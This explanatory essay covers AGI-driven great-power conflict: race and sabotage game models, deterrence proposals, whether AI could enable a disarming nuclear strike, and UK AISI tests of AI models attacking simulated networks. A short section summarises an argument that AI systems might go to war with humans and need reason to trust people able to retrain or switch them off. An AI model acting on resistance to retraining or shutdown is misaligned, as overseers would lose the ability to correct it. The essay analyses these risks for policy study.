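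Burdette and Demelash examine when a preventive attack would be likely if AGI did transform the balance of power. They work through three scenarios and judge the absolute probability of war to be low. They find that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

That second finding suggests that, in the scenario, A might reach AGI without any interference from B and then bomb B's data centres to stop it catching up. One plausible explanation is that a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to attack a strong opponent on the basis of a forecast, whereas a state that already has AGI knows roughly what it can do and can attack from a position of strength.

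These are judgements about something that has never happened, and others disagree. Patell and Guest put Burdette and Demelash at the low end of opinion on how likely preventive conflict is, and Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) at the high end. The latter's *Superintelligence Strategy* predicts that states will sabotage any rival that gets too far ahead.

### Racing, waiting and sabotage in game models

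Governments that understood these dangers might agree to slow down. Game theorists have tried to work out when this would happen, and their answers depend mostly on what they assume about a state that holds back.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country builds AGI first, and the other gets a smaller payoff from adopting it later. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall to reflect the added danger of a catastrophe.

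Suppose coming first is worth 100 and coming second 20, and a country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a 25 percent chance of coming first. If both keep to the baseline, each can expect 60. A country that accelerates alone can expect 80, minus the shared cost.

If the shared cost is 10, a country that accelerates alone gets 70, compared with 60 if neither accelerates. Accelerating is also the better choice if the rival accelerates, so both race and get 50 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off than if they had both held back.

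If the shared cost is 30, accelerating alone is worth only 50, so mutual restraint becomes stable. Mutual racing is also stable, at 30 each, because a country whose rival is already racing bears the shared cost whatever it does. The countries then have a coordination problem, since each needs to be confident that the other will hold back. Mutual restraint is stable when the shared cost exceeds the amount that accelerating adds to a country's chance of winning, multiplied by the difference in value between first and second place, which here is 0.25 × 80, or 20.

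In a repeated version of the RAND model, the countries choose again each round, with some chance of AGI arriving and smaller returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Cooperation is easier when AGI seems far away. With a shared cost of 10 and a 10 percent chance of AGI per round, restraint holds if careful development earns about 1.1 more per round than racing alone would. With a 50 percent chance, it has to earn 10 more. The model keeps this chance constant. If the chance rose as AGI approached, an agreement could last for years and then fail near the end, when both sides needed it most.

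Abraham and colleagues make several other assumptions that favour racing or leave out possible trouble. In their model, coming second brings no advantage, though in practice a follower might benefit from copying the leader. Both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks. Neither can attack the other, and the danger of war appears only as one part of the shared cost.

In Root's simplest model, the United States and China would get the highest growth by cooperating, but the dominant outcome is that they sabotage each other. Adding wonder weapons, repeated play or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. Repeated play can make cooperation possible in the model by Abraham and colleagues, however, so it would be unwise to assume that a longer rivalry is calmer. Root finds that cooperation may become possible when he adds growing dangers that threaten both countries,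 such as misuse or loss of control.

In both of these models, a large enough shared danger can lead the countries to hold back. David Tan's *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion. In his model, two states could each deploy AGI now. If the system is safe, the state that deploys it gets its full value and the other gets nothing. If the system is unsafe, the catastrophe harms both equally.

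Suppose AGI is worth 50, deploying it costs 1, and there is a 50 percent chance of a catastrophe in which each state loses 100. A state that deploys first can expect 25 − 50 − 1, or −26. A state that lets its rival deploy can expect −50. Deploying is better by 24, so the state deploys even though it expects a loss. If each state would lose 1,000 in the catastrophe, the figures are −476 and −500, and deploying is still better by 24. The size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the choice because a state suffers the same loss whichever state deploys.

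Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of AGI values in which a state deploys at an expected loss. If a catastrophe would cause a loss of 100, the region covers any AGI worth between 2 and 102. If the loss would be 1,000, the region extends to 1,002. A worse catastrophe therefore does not slow the race, and it widens the range of values for which racing is irrational for everyone.

This comparison leaves out the possibility that neither state deploys, which would give both 0, much better than −26. A state would choose −26 only if it was convinced that its rival would otherwise deploy, and the paper does assume that the rival will accelerate. In the paper's version of a nuclear stand-off, a state that waits survives, so the prospect of a more destructive war does deter attack. The disagreement with Abraham and colleagues is mostly about whether the two sides can still stop together.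 Tan's answer applies to a race that neither side can stop, and his equations do not show that the US–China race is of that kind.

Distrust between the two sides' engineers makes Tan's result worse. If A thinks its own system has a 50 percent chance of being safe and B's has only a 40 percent chance, and a catastrophe would mean a loss of 100, then A should deploy to keep B from going first, even if AGI is worth nothing to A. B may believe the reverse, which would give it the same reason to deploy first.

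Tan proposes changing the payoffs. A state could post a deposit that it would lose if it deployed AGI without independent safety certification. However, the ideal deposit would be twice the cost of the catastrophe, which he admits nobody could pay. It is also unclear who could collect it from the United States or China. Alternatively, the winner could share the gains. In his example, the loser would need about 49.5 percent of the value of AGI.

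*The Manhattan Trap* is more hopeful because it describes the race as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers that nobody races and races only because it expects the other to. Katzke and Futerman conclude this by considering the dangers of winning as well as losing. A state that races could provoke a war, lose control of its superintelligence, or see whoever controls the system seize power at home. A president who thought those dangers were small and the prize enormous would still face a prisoner's dilemma.

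### When the opponent is an AI system

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies the same bargaining theory to conflict between humans and AI. He considers AGI with broadly human abilities and argues that two of the usual causes of war would be especially strong. The sides would misjudge each other, because people find it hard to measure what AI systems can do or to interpret how they work, and because AI systems may analyse the same information differently from people. They would also struggle to make believable promises, because an AI's capabilities could jump.

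Goldstein adds that humans and AI systems may find it harder than rivals such as A and B to settle on limits to a war. Human enemies share customs and landmarks that help them do this, such as sparing hospitals or stopping at a river, but the same limits may not be obvious to both humans and AI systems. His suggested remedies include measuring AI capabilities better, limiting how quickly they improve, designing systems to resemble humans, and giving AI a role in democratic institutions.

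Unlike B, which can't control how fast A's power grows, humans can decide whether to train a more powerful AI system, so they could avoid the sudden shift in power that makes promises worthless. This only helps if human governments are not racing each other. An AI system would also need some reason to trust a bargain with people who can retrain it or switch it off. If no institution can enforce the bargain, each side's fear of the other could still lead to war.

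### Threatening to sabotage the leader

If B attacks because it expects to decline, giving it a way to stop the decline without a war might keep the peace. This is the attraction of mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. States would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects, by means ranging from covertly spoiling a training run to physically destroying data centres. They would also keep dangerous AI capabilities and advanced chips away from terrorists and other rogue actors, and stay competitive in AI.

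The proposal is partly a prediction that a state will act against a rival's vastly superior AI project in any case, because the project threatens the state's survival whether the rival keeps or loses control of the AI. Announcing in advance that it will act would at least warn everyone that racing would provoke this response.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the plan in a RAND paper, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, and Mazarr restates their main objections in a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. They doubt the threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be good enough to justify starting a war, especially as there is no obvious point at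 which to attack. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival acted could block the attack. Meanwhile, each side would watch the other with "an intensity verging on paranoia".

The objection about hundreds of targets is strongest against missile strikes. An intelligence service might spoil one crucial training run by corrupting data or damaging a power supply, a far smaller job than destroying a country's AI industry. But small acts of sabotage would delay A for less time, and B would have to repeat them. A would presumably respond in kind, and the two countries could end up in the mutual sabotage that Root's simplest model predicts, whereas MAIM is supposed to work like nuclear deterrence, in which nobody carries out the threat.

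Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later responded to the critics. Patell and Guest quote the response's claim that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". If that is true, B will want the ability to sabotage A whatever the critics say about stability, and the realistic choice is between an explicit system of threats and an improvised one. Patell and Guest object that the response doesn't consider whether a state could deliberately earn its rivals' trust.

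Mazarr also thinks the comparison with nuclear deterrence is backwards. In the Cold War, a first strike was pointless because both sides could retaliate, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to strike first. This criticism is persuasive for physical attacks. In the earlier example, B's readiness to bomb A's data centres would make A think an attack was more likely, and A might strike first even if it put the chance at only 11 or 20 percent. Quiet, early sabotage is less dangerous, but it also does less to reassure a state that fears its rival is about to become unbeatable.

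### Making an attack less useful

In the Perry World House and RAND volume, Karl Mueller describes three ways to prevent attacks on AGI projects. A state can protect its facilities so that an attack seems likely to fail, threaten to punish the attacker, or offer rewards for leaving the facilities alone. The threat of punishment is weaker against covert attacks. Everyone would know who had launched a volley of missiles, but A might never find out who killed a scientist or corrupted a training run, and it can't credibly threaten an attacker it can't identify.

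Protection still works when the attacker is unknown, and it is central to the Rideout strategy. Frelinger and Mueller drew inspiration from the measures that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. They want the United States to build a more resilient AI sector and develop defences against its rivals' fast-changing AI weapons. They aim to avoid a strategic disaster whichever way the race goes, without trying to slow AI down.

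Mazarr proposes a similar plan, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, while each watched the other closely and invested enough to avoid falling far behind. The most important part is resilience, which includes dispersing and hiding AI facilities and better preparing power grids, computer networks and the public for AI-enabled attacks.

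Resilience undermines MAIM, which works only if B can threaten A's data centres. Rideout would make them hard to destroy. A would then have less reason to fear a surprise attack, but B would lose its easiest way to stop A's rise. Whether B felt safer would depend on its own defences and on whether its nuclear weapons could still deter A.

Mazarr is not very worried about a preventive attack because he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields. New discoveries would need testing and new products would need factories, so no single moment would let one side dominate the other. He notes that most reports describe Chinese experts as seeing a gradual competition in which spreading AI through the economy matters as much as having the best model. If Beijing sees it that way, it has little reason to strike first now.

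But an advantage can grow quickly even in small steps, as A's did in the earlier table, so gradual progress gives B time to respond only if it is also slow. Mazarr accepts that a single, profound threshold could change both sides' calculations, but he argues that resilience would still absorb some of the shock. Of these plans, resilience seems the safest choice, since a state gains from it under almost any forecast of AI progress and can start building it without its rival's agreement.

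### Promising restraint and checking it

A could also try to persuade B that it won't abuse its power, a strategy Patell and Guest call restraint. Under it, the United States would decide not to threaten the survival of other countries even if AI let it do so easily, and would try to make that decision believable.

A may not need to reassure B completely, only enough to make attacking a worse gamble than waiting. Suppose B gives a 50 percent chance to each of three things: that AI can confer decisive power, that A will get that power if it can, and that A would then use it to destroy B. B would then put its risk of destruction at 12.5 percent. If attacking A would certainly remove that risk, but B would lose a tenth as much in the attack as it would if A destroyed it, B attacks. If A can lower B's estimate of the third chance to 20 percent, the total risk falls to 5 percent and B holds off.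 A's promise not to destroy B may not need to last forever either, since B might expect to catch up later.

Patell and Guest describe two obstacles to making the promise believable. First, AI could make A so powerful that today's incentives no longer matter. A hostile government could pretend to be restrained, wait until it had a decisive advantage, and then break its word. Losing its reputation might seem trivial compared with what it could gain, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary. Second, governments change. B might believe today's leaders but still fear their successors, or fear how near-total power would change the current leaders.

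For this reason Patell and Guest also look for what they call foreclosure guarantees, which would make it difficult or impossible for the United States to destroy a rival state even if it later wanted to. They consider limits built into AI systems or hardware, and rules about who may use the systems and who can authorise war. Some of their stronger ideas depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. They concede that these measures would probably not be enough if B was certain that America would get a decisive advantage and wanted to use it.

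One reply to the complaint that restraint helps America's enemies is that a preventive war would do great harm to the United States even if it won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes chose to design its nuclear forces for stability rather than victory.

A promise not to build superintelligence might be easier to verify than a promise not to misuse it. *The Manhattan Trap* argues that a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be integrated into the rest of the economy, and that verification has worked under those conditions before. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, writing for Perry World House and RAND, are much less optimistic about verifying limits on AI in general. They say military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need deep access to each country's military and economic secrets. They propose instead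 that leading states and companies form a cartel to agree on standards, such as watermarks or separate hardware, that make military AI recognisable.

The two positions are compatible if a superintelligence project needs a few enormous, unusual facilities. If a state could build superintelligence in the same data centres that serve its businesses, Vaynman and Volpe's objection would also apply to the Katzke and Futerman plan. Inspections could also backfire late in the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* predicts that good monitoring would calm both sides while AGI was distant, but set off a sprint when it showed one of them getting close. Tan therefore wants to pair verification with an agreement to share the gains.

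American policy experts have also begun to consider intervention. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) recommends running a scenario exercise on "when and how the United States might intervene" to keep China from reaching AGI. The recommendation doesn't endorse bombing, mention data centres or specify whether intervention would mean sanctions, sabotage or missiles. The exercise might show that strikes would fail or cause a larger war, which would be useful to know before a crisis. But if Chinese officials took the exercise as a sign that Washington was planning an attack, they would have more reason to move first.

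The same recommendations include better ways to track the inputs to AGI and diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI's possible emergence. CNAS also advises the United States to prepare to steal or reverse-engineer the technology if China gets it first. Successful theft would let a state that has fallen behind narrow the coming gap in power at much less risk than a preventive war. However, a leading state that expected theft would have a reason to use its advantage sooner.

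## Whether AI could disarm a rival in a single strike

Striking first is far more attractive if the victim can't hit back, but a disarming strike would have to succeed within minutes, before the victim could fire its weapons.

In the Perry World House and RAND volume, Fearon compares war between states without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the bigger and more skilful side usually wins. When each side can destroy the other's cities, a confrontation is more like an auction, in which the sides bid by accepting more risk of nuclear war. A state that cares more about the outcome can outbid its rival even while its army is losing. Better AI could give one state a much stronger army and economy, but its rival could still bid as long as it could retaliate. To prevent that, the stronger state would have to disarm the rival or build an almost perfect defence against the rival's nuclear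 weapons.

### What A would have to destroy

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) lists six things an attacker must do at the same time. It must keep the other side from launching on warning, destroy its submarines, mobile launchers and silos, shoot down any missiles that survive, and overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks cost has prevented such a strike so far and that AI could remove much of that cost.

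Silos are the easiest targets to find because they don't move and A already knows where they are. But only a near-direct hit will destroy them, and their missiles can launch within minutes. Many nuclear states plan to launch on warning, which means firing when sensors detect an attack, before anything has landed. A therefore has to hit the silos before B's leaders can decide to fire. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale estimates that missiles from submarines near B's coast could reach inland targets in under ten minutes, while B's leaders would need at least fifteen to assess the warning and order a response. AI could make A's missiles more accurate and find software flaws that A could use to delay or confuse B's warning system, though Pimpale doubts that A could simply take over that system.

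Most bombers also sit at known airfields in peacetime. Once alerted, B could scatter them or keep some in the air, and A would have to track each one until destroying it.

Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, which the United States, Britain and France do not. The trucks normally stay in garrison, where they are easy targets, and disperse when tension rises. Two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, agree that AI could help to find them. In *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview (2026), Winter-Levy says that American satellites and listening posts already collect more data than analysts can process, and that a program could be trained to recognise the trucks from photographs of Chinese military parades. This could shrink the area A has to search by orders of magnitude.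 B could respond by putting nets over roads, building dummy trucks, driving faster or shooting down satellites. It could also move the trucks at night or under cloud, but this would work less well against radar satellites, because radar works in the dark and through cloud.

Submarines at sea are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar almost completely, so navies mostly rely on sound to find them, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. Winter-Levy compares locating them to finding needles in a haystack, except that the attacker must find every needle at the same time.

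Pimpale thinks two kinds of satellite could do much of the searching. Synthetic aperture radar can't detect a submarine below the surface, but research suggests that it can sometimes detect the wake a moving one leaves on the surface. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of a radar constellation in 2028. Lidar, which measures distance with pulses of laser light, might detect even a stationary submarine down to about 200 metres, though only in clear weather. Both methods would give only occasional sightings. An hour after a sighting, a submarine moving at 5 knots could be anywhere in an area of about 80 square nautical miles, and after a day that area would grow to about 45,000. Underwater drones would therefore have to follow each submarine once it was sighted. Today's drones are not autonomous enough to do this, so AI would have to provide that autonomy as well as better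 analysis of the data.

A could also attack the leaders who would order retaliation and the networks that would carry the order, but some states have prepared for this. British submarines carry a "letter of last resort" with the prime minister's instructions in case the government no longer exists. According to West Point's Modern War Institute, Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, a semi-automatic Soviet system that passes launch authority to lower levels if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch automatically if its command system came under threat. Attacking B's command links could therefore set off the retaliation that A was trying to prevent.

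The operation would be easiest in peacetime, when trucks are in garrison, bombers are parked and only a handful of submarines are at sea. According to Pimpale, A would then need only to find those submarines and hit everything else before B could launch. But leaders have the least reason to start a nuclear war in peacetime. In a crisis that tempted A to strike, B would probably have already sent out its submarines and trucks.

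### How many weapons would survive

Suppose B has 100 targets, and A has the same chance of destroying each one. Suppose the outcomes are also independent, so missing one target makes A no more likely to miss another. If the kill rate is 99 percent, the chance of destroying all 100 is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. The last column of the table shows the results for 400 targets.

| Kill rate for each target | Average number surviving out of 100 | Chance that A destroys all 100 | Chance that A destroys all 400 |
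|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | Almost zero |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 2% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 67% |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% | 96% |

At 99 percent, there is a 37 percent chance that exactly one target survives and a 26 percent chance that two or more do. One survivor could be enough to retaliate, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy.

A kill rate of 99 percent is itself hard to reach, because A must find each target, recognise it, reach it before it moves or fires, and have a weapon that works and lands close enough. If each of these five steps succeeds 99 percent of the time, the overall kill rate is only 95 percent, and A has less than a 1 percent chance of destroying all 100 targets.

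A could fire several weapons at each target. If each weapon succeeds 90 percent of the time and failures are independent, two per target will destroy 99 percent of targets and three will destroy 99.9 percent. But extra weapons don't help if they are all aimed at the wrong place. If A has an independent 2 percent chance of being wrong about each target's location, it can expect to destroy at most 98 percent of targets, and its chance of destroying all 100 is at most about 13 percent.

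Independence is a poor assumption because many of A's failures would have a common cause. One program might analyse all the satellite images, and one guidance system might steer all the missiles. Suppose A's system has a 10 percent chance of containing a hidden flaw that ruins the whole attack, and otherwise works perfectly. A then has a 90 percent chance of destroying all 100 targets, about the same as with independent strikes that each succeed 99.9 percent of the time. But a failure among independent strikes would usually leave only one target intact, while the hidden flaw would leave all 100, and B could retaliate with everything it has. Buying more missiles would not reduce that risk, and A could not measure it in advance because it could not rehearse the attack.

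Shared failures can also help A. As with the drones in the earlier example, one software flaw might stop all B's trucks at once.

Decoys break the assumption in another way, because B designs them to cause errors. Suppose B hides 100 real trucks among 900 dummies, and A's AI correctly classifies 99 percent of each. On average, A would target 99 real trucks and nine dummies, and miss one real truck that the AI mistook for a dummy. A could tell the AI to shoot whenever in doubt, but would then need far more missiles. If B worked out which features the AI relied on, it might make most of its real trucks look like dummies, causing many errors at once.

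### Making a disarming strike affordable

Pimpale's case that AI could make such a strike possible by the mid-2030s is mainly about money. He uses the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other side pays to defeat it. If B can build another missile for $1 million and A needs a $10 million interceptor to stop it, A loses however rich it is. If AI cut the price of each interceptor to $100,000, A could afford to keep buying them.

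He expects much of the saving to come from white-collar work, and he doesn't assume any progress in robotics. At two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, research and development takes 28 to 48 percent of spending, and administration and sales take another 21 or 22 percent. Components can be expensive for similar reasons. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its parts may cost a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for design and testing, spread over few units.

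These figures support a large saving, but not clearly the tenfold one he predicts. If AI made all the research, administration and sales at the two companies free, the remaining costs would be 31 to 51 percent of today's spending. A tenfold saving would also require production costs to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. Some production costs would fall, since they include engineering work and expensive components. But A would be building interceptors by the tens of thousands, and in production runs that long, design is already a small part of the cost of each unit. In his own example, a tenfold cut would only bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the price of B's missile, and reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold cut.

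The plan relies on interceptors because Pimpale expects some of B's weapons to survive. He calls current defences grossly inadequate, since the United States has only 44 long-range interceptors, each with about a 55 percent chance of hitting. Firing four at each warhead would raise the chance of a hit to 96 percent if the shots were independent, but 44 interceptors would then cover only 11 warheads, and the chance of stopping all 11 would be about 63 percent. He thinks cheap production could provide thousands of interceptors on the ground and about 100,000 in orbit. So many are needed in orbit partly because the satellites keep moving, and only a small share would be within reach of B's missiles at any moment.

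Some historical evidence supports his view. Pimpale reports that a secret American study in 1983 concluded, on generous assumptions, that the new MX missile might be able to destroy all 1,398 Soviet missile silos. American forces could also track almost all Soviet missile submarines at the time. This shows that submarines can be tracked in principle, though Soviet ones later became quieter.

Better accuracy could also make a strike easier to contemplate. Pimpale cites 2017 work by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, who found that modern missiles are much more accurate than Cold War missiles. If future missiles land within a few metres of their targets, A could use much smaller warheads with little fallout. Pimpale estimates that the attack might then kill tens of thousands rather than millions.

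Pimpale's scenario doesn't require superintelligence. Between 2032 and 2038, AI agents would do most programming and routine office work, while people ran experiments and handled what AI did badly. One country would have a large lead and would need to keep it for the two to five years it took to build the satellites, interceptors and missiles. The need to keep that lead may be the weakest part of the plan. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months and says it could easily reverse. If B stayed seven months behind, it would match the AI that A had at the start long before A finished building. He expects the lead to grow because AI will speed up its own development and governments will guard their secrets more closely. His argument therefore depends on a growing gap, which believers in an intelligence explosion also expect.

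A would also have to choose between secrecy and openness. If A built its forces openly, B might give in without a fight, but B would also have years to prepare a response. Secrecy would give B less warning, and Pimpale imagines A disguising orbiting nuclear weapons as a data centre in space. But B's spies might discover the scheme, and A would have to attack to gain anything from it.

### What B could do about it

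Fearon thinks B would have many ways to keep its deterrent, even without AGI. It could add decoys, hide more of its weapons, or choose routes and launch times at random. If missile submarines could no longer hide in the oceans, the United States, Russia and China could put them in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where an enemy's navy could not follow.

A missile shield would face similar problems, because bombs don't have to arrive on ordinary missiles. B could use hypersonic weapons or orbiting warheads that change course unpredictably. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a very long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo that missile defences would not stop, and Fearon thinks it is doing so partly because it fears American missile defence. B could also smuggle small nuclear bombs into A's cities in advance. Fearon points out that drug smugglers get through despite great efforts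 to stop them, and that Ukraine smuggled attack drones deep into Russia before using them against airfields.

Some of these remedies are themselves dangerous. A nuclear bomb hidden in a city could go off by accident or fall into the hands of someone who wanted to use it. Fearon accepts that restoring deterrence could be dangerous as well as expensive, but he argues that A would still not be able to attack safely.

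He also argues that it is pointless to debate what happens if an AGI can do anything physics allows. If it can brainwash B's generals, nuclear weapons are probably far from B's biggest problem. This is a fair complaint about some of the wilder scenarios, but it doesn't apply to Pimpale's argument, which relies on radar, lidar, drones and interceptors that engineers already understand.

Edward Geist of RAND, whose book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) Fearon draws on, applies the earlier argument about sensor fusion (combining data from many sensors) to a nuclear first strike. One difficulty is deciding which reports describe the same object. If two sensors each report 100 objects, the reports can be paired in more than 10¹⁵⁷ ways. Computers can still find the best pairing of two lists quickly, but with three or more lists the general problem is NP-hard. Geist concludes that even a superintelligence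 could not solve the problem well enough for a disarming strike, and that B could make it harder by adding decoys.

The argument is stronger here than for ordinary battles, because an approximate answer may leave a submarine intact. But a general result about large cases doesn't show that this problem can't be solved. B might have only five or ten submarines at sea, and A could follow some of them from port. Geist is more convincing when he says that A may lack the information it needs, for instance because no sensor has detected a submarine.

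AI would also help B hide. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that underwater drones could imitate the signature of a missile submarine. These decoys might be a cheap defence, since A would have to assign a pursuer to each one. The essay also predicts that any lead in hiding or finding will be brief and hard to judge at the time, so A might be ahead for six months without being sure enough to act on it.

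Pimpale replies that A's AI would let it answer each of B's measures faster and at lower cost. If B digs new silos, A can buy more missiles for less than the silos cost. The argument works for silos and perhaps for ordinary missiles. It is less convincing for nets, dummy trucks and drones playing recorded submarine noise, which are cheap and need little advanced technology, and it fails for a bomb that is already in the city.

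Winter-Levy thinks the result depends on whether AI-based advantages appear faster than B can adapt. He and Lalwani accept that a very fast takeoff, or a slow bureaucracy, could leave B vulnerable for a time. B might also not see some of the change, since A could greatly improve its analysis of data it already collects without launching anything new. B would much more easily notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit. So A might secretly get better at finding B's weapons years before it had the shield against the ones it missed.

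### How much damage A would accept

Many of these disagreements are about facts. Pimpale thinks satellites and drones will be able to follow submarines, while Winter-Levy doubts it. They also disagree about whether AI can make missile defence cheaper than missiles and decoys, and about which side will adapt faster. Tests could settle some of these questions, for instance by measuring how often radar satellites detect submarine wakes in rough seas, but governments would probably keep the results secret.

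Even if everyone accepted the same numbers, other disagreements would remain, including over how much retaliation an attacker could tolerate. According to the 80,000 Hours summary of the interview, a strike that is 95 percent effective would change little, because the surviving 5 percent of Russia's or China's arsenal could still do unacceptable damage to the United States. If B had 300 warheads, 5 percent would be 15. Pimpale writes that A's success depends heavily on whether it can tolerate losing "a city or two", and thinks authoritarian governments and countries already at war may be more willing to accept that loss.

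Missile defence can turn this into a dispute about facts again. If 15 warheads survive and A's defences have a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance that none gets through is about 21 percent. If the defences have a 99 percent chance of stopping each one, it is 86 percent. A cautious leader would refuse both risks, since even the second carries about a one-in-seven chance of losing at least one city. A leader who expected B to dominate the world within a year might accept the second.

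A's leaders might also hope that B would not retaliate. After the attack, A would still have most of its own weapons, and B's cities would be largely intact if A had used small warheads on military targets. A surviving commander with 15 warheads would know that firing them could lead A to destroy what was left of B. Pimpale expects a state without the means to retaliate to surrender, and a state with a few missiles might surrender too. But A could not count on that, particularly if B had already arranged to retaliate through an automatic system or orders in a sealed letter.

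Lalwani doubts that a president would trust an AI's assessment of where all of China's nuclear weapons were enough to launch hundreds of warheads based on it. Fearon also thinks a planned strike is unlikely, because he sees few situations in which leaders would consider the political gains worth the risk. He worries more about a severe crisis, in which a better chance that a strike would succeed could make each side more afraid of a surprise attack by the other.

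Pimpale also has to account for alliances. If China attacked the United States, Britain and France would have a treaty commitment to respond, so China might have to disarm three nuclear powers at once. It's unclear whether either ally would go to war, but even a modest chance would mean China had to target their submarines too.

These arguments suggest that the kind of AI Pimpale describes is unlikely to make a disarming strike on Russia, China or the United States reliable, mainly because of submarines and how long A would need to keep its lead. A strike on a country with a few dozen weapons and no submarines at sea would be much easier. If AI far exceeded human ability, forecasts of what satellites and drones can do would be less reliable, and so would Fearon's list of countermeasures.

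### Attacking through computer networks

A cyberattack might avoid much of this hardware. The "splendid first cyber strike" in Mitre's Senate testimony would leave B's missiles usable. To disarm B, a cyberattack would also have to stop orders from reaching missile crews or stop the missiles from working.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested how well AI models can break into simulated computer networks. One simulation, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model was the first to complete it, in three of ten attempts. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of the model completed it in six of ten attempts. The newer version was also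 the first to complete another simulation, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes Cooling Tower as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system.

Both ranges were easier to attack than a real target, because the model already had access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

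AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted attack route. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported in December that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A typical successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra took about 15 hours and cost $168. The models designed experiments to test their ideas and built some of their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

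AISI switched off the models' safeguards for the test. The network's computers had automatic protection, but no security team, human or AI, was defending them. Some standard Windows defences were off, and a mistake in the router's settings gave the models an easier start than AISI intended. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who warned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He added that the test gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

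These results show rapid progress, from a weakly defended network in April to a hardened one by December, but they are still far from the reliability a disarming strike would need. Ten successes in ten runs would be consistent with a true success rate as low as about 74 percent. To show a rate of 99.9 percent with 95 percent confidence, a model would need about 3,000 successes in a row.

The Modern War Institute essay cites an estimate that the American nuclear command system contains more than 250 separate systems on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Ordinary hackers have an advantage because they need to find only one way in. But an attacker trying to cut off every missile crew must block every route an order could take, because B can still get an order through if one route works.

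A shared flaw could reverse this advantage. Lohn (2025) warns in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* that software could become more uniform if a few AI systems write most of it, so that one weakness appears in many places. If B used the same AI to write the code for its radios, warning computers and launch equipment, A might disable all of them through a single flaw. B could reduce the danger by keeping some old or unusual equipment in service, even if it performed worse.

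Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined how AI might affect nine common arguments that cyber conflict favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 further claims about what cyber conflict is like. He found no single answer. AI could find flaws for attackers to exploit or for defenders to fix. It could also let attackers make more attempts, which would make at least one success more likely but give defenders more chances to notice.

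In Lohn's analysis, A has a reason to use a cyber weapon early and without warning, because B could repair the flaw the weapon exploits. He suggests that AI could weaken this pressure. If A could find a new way into B's networks whenever it wanted, it would lose less by waiting and might not have to plant malicious code there during a crisis. He adds that surprise would also matter less if AI made attackers so dominant that B couldn't protect itself even after a warning, but he is far from sure this will happen.

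B could also disconnect its most important systems from outside networks. Nuclear systems already rely on this considerably, and Fearon thinks states would do it much more thoroughly if they feared AI. Some links must stay open because submarines and trucks receive orders by radio or sound. For these, he suggests strong encryption together with random codes printed on paper, since an AI could not read paper in a locked safe without an insider's help.

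Fearon's main objection is that the effects of a cyberattack on command systems would be temporary. B would still have its missiles, and its engineers would eventually restore communications. A would have to follow up with physical attacks or overthrow B's government before they did. Fearon notes that malicious code might also damage the weapons themselves, as Stuxnet damaged centrifuges, and that repairs could then take much longer.

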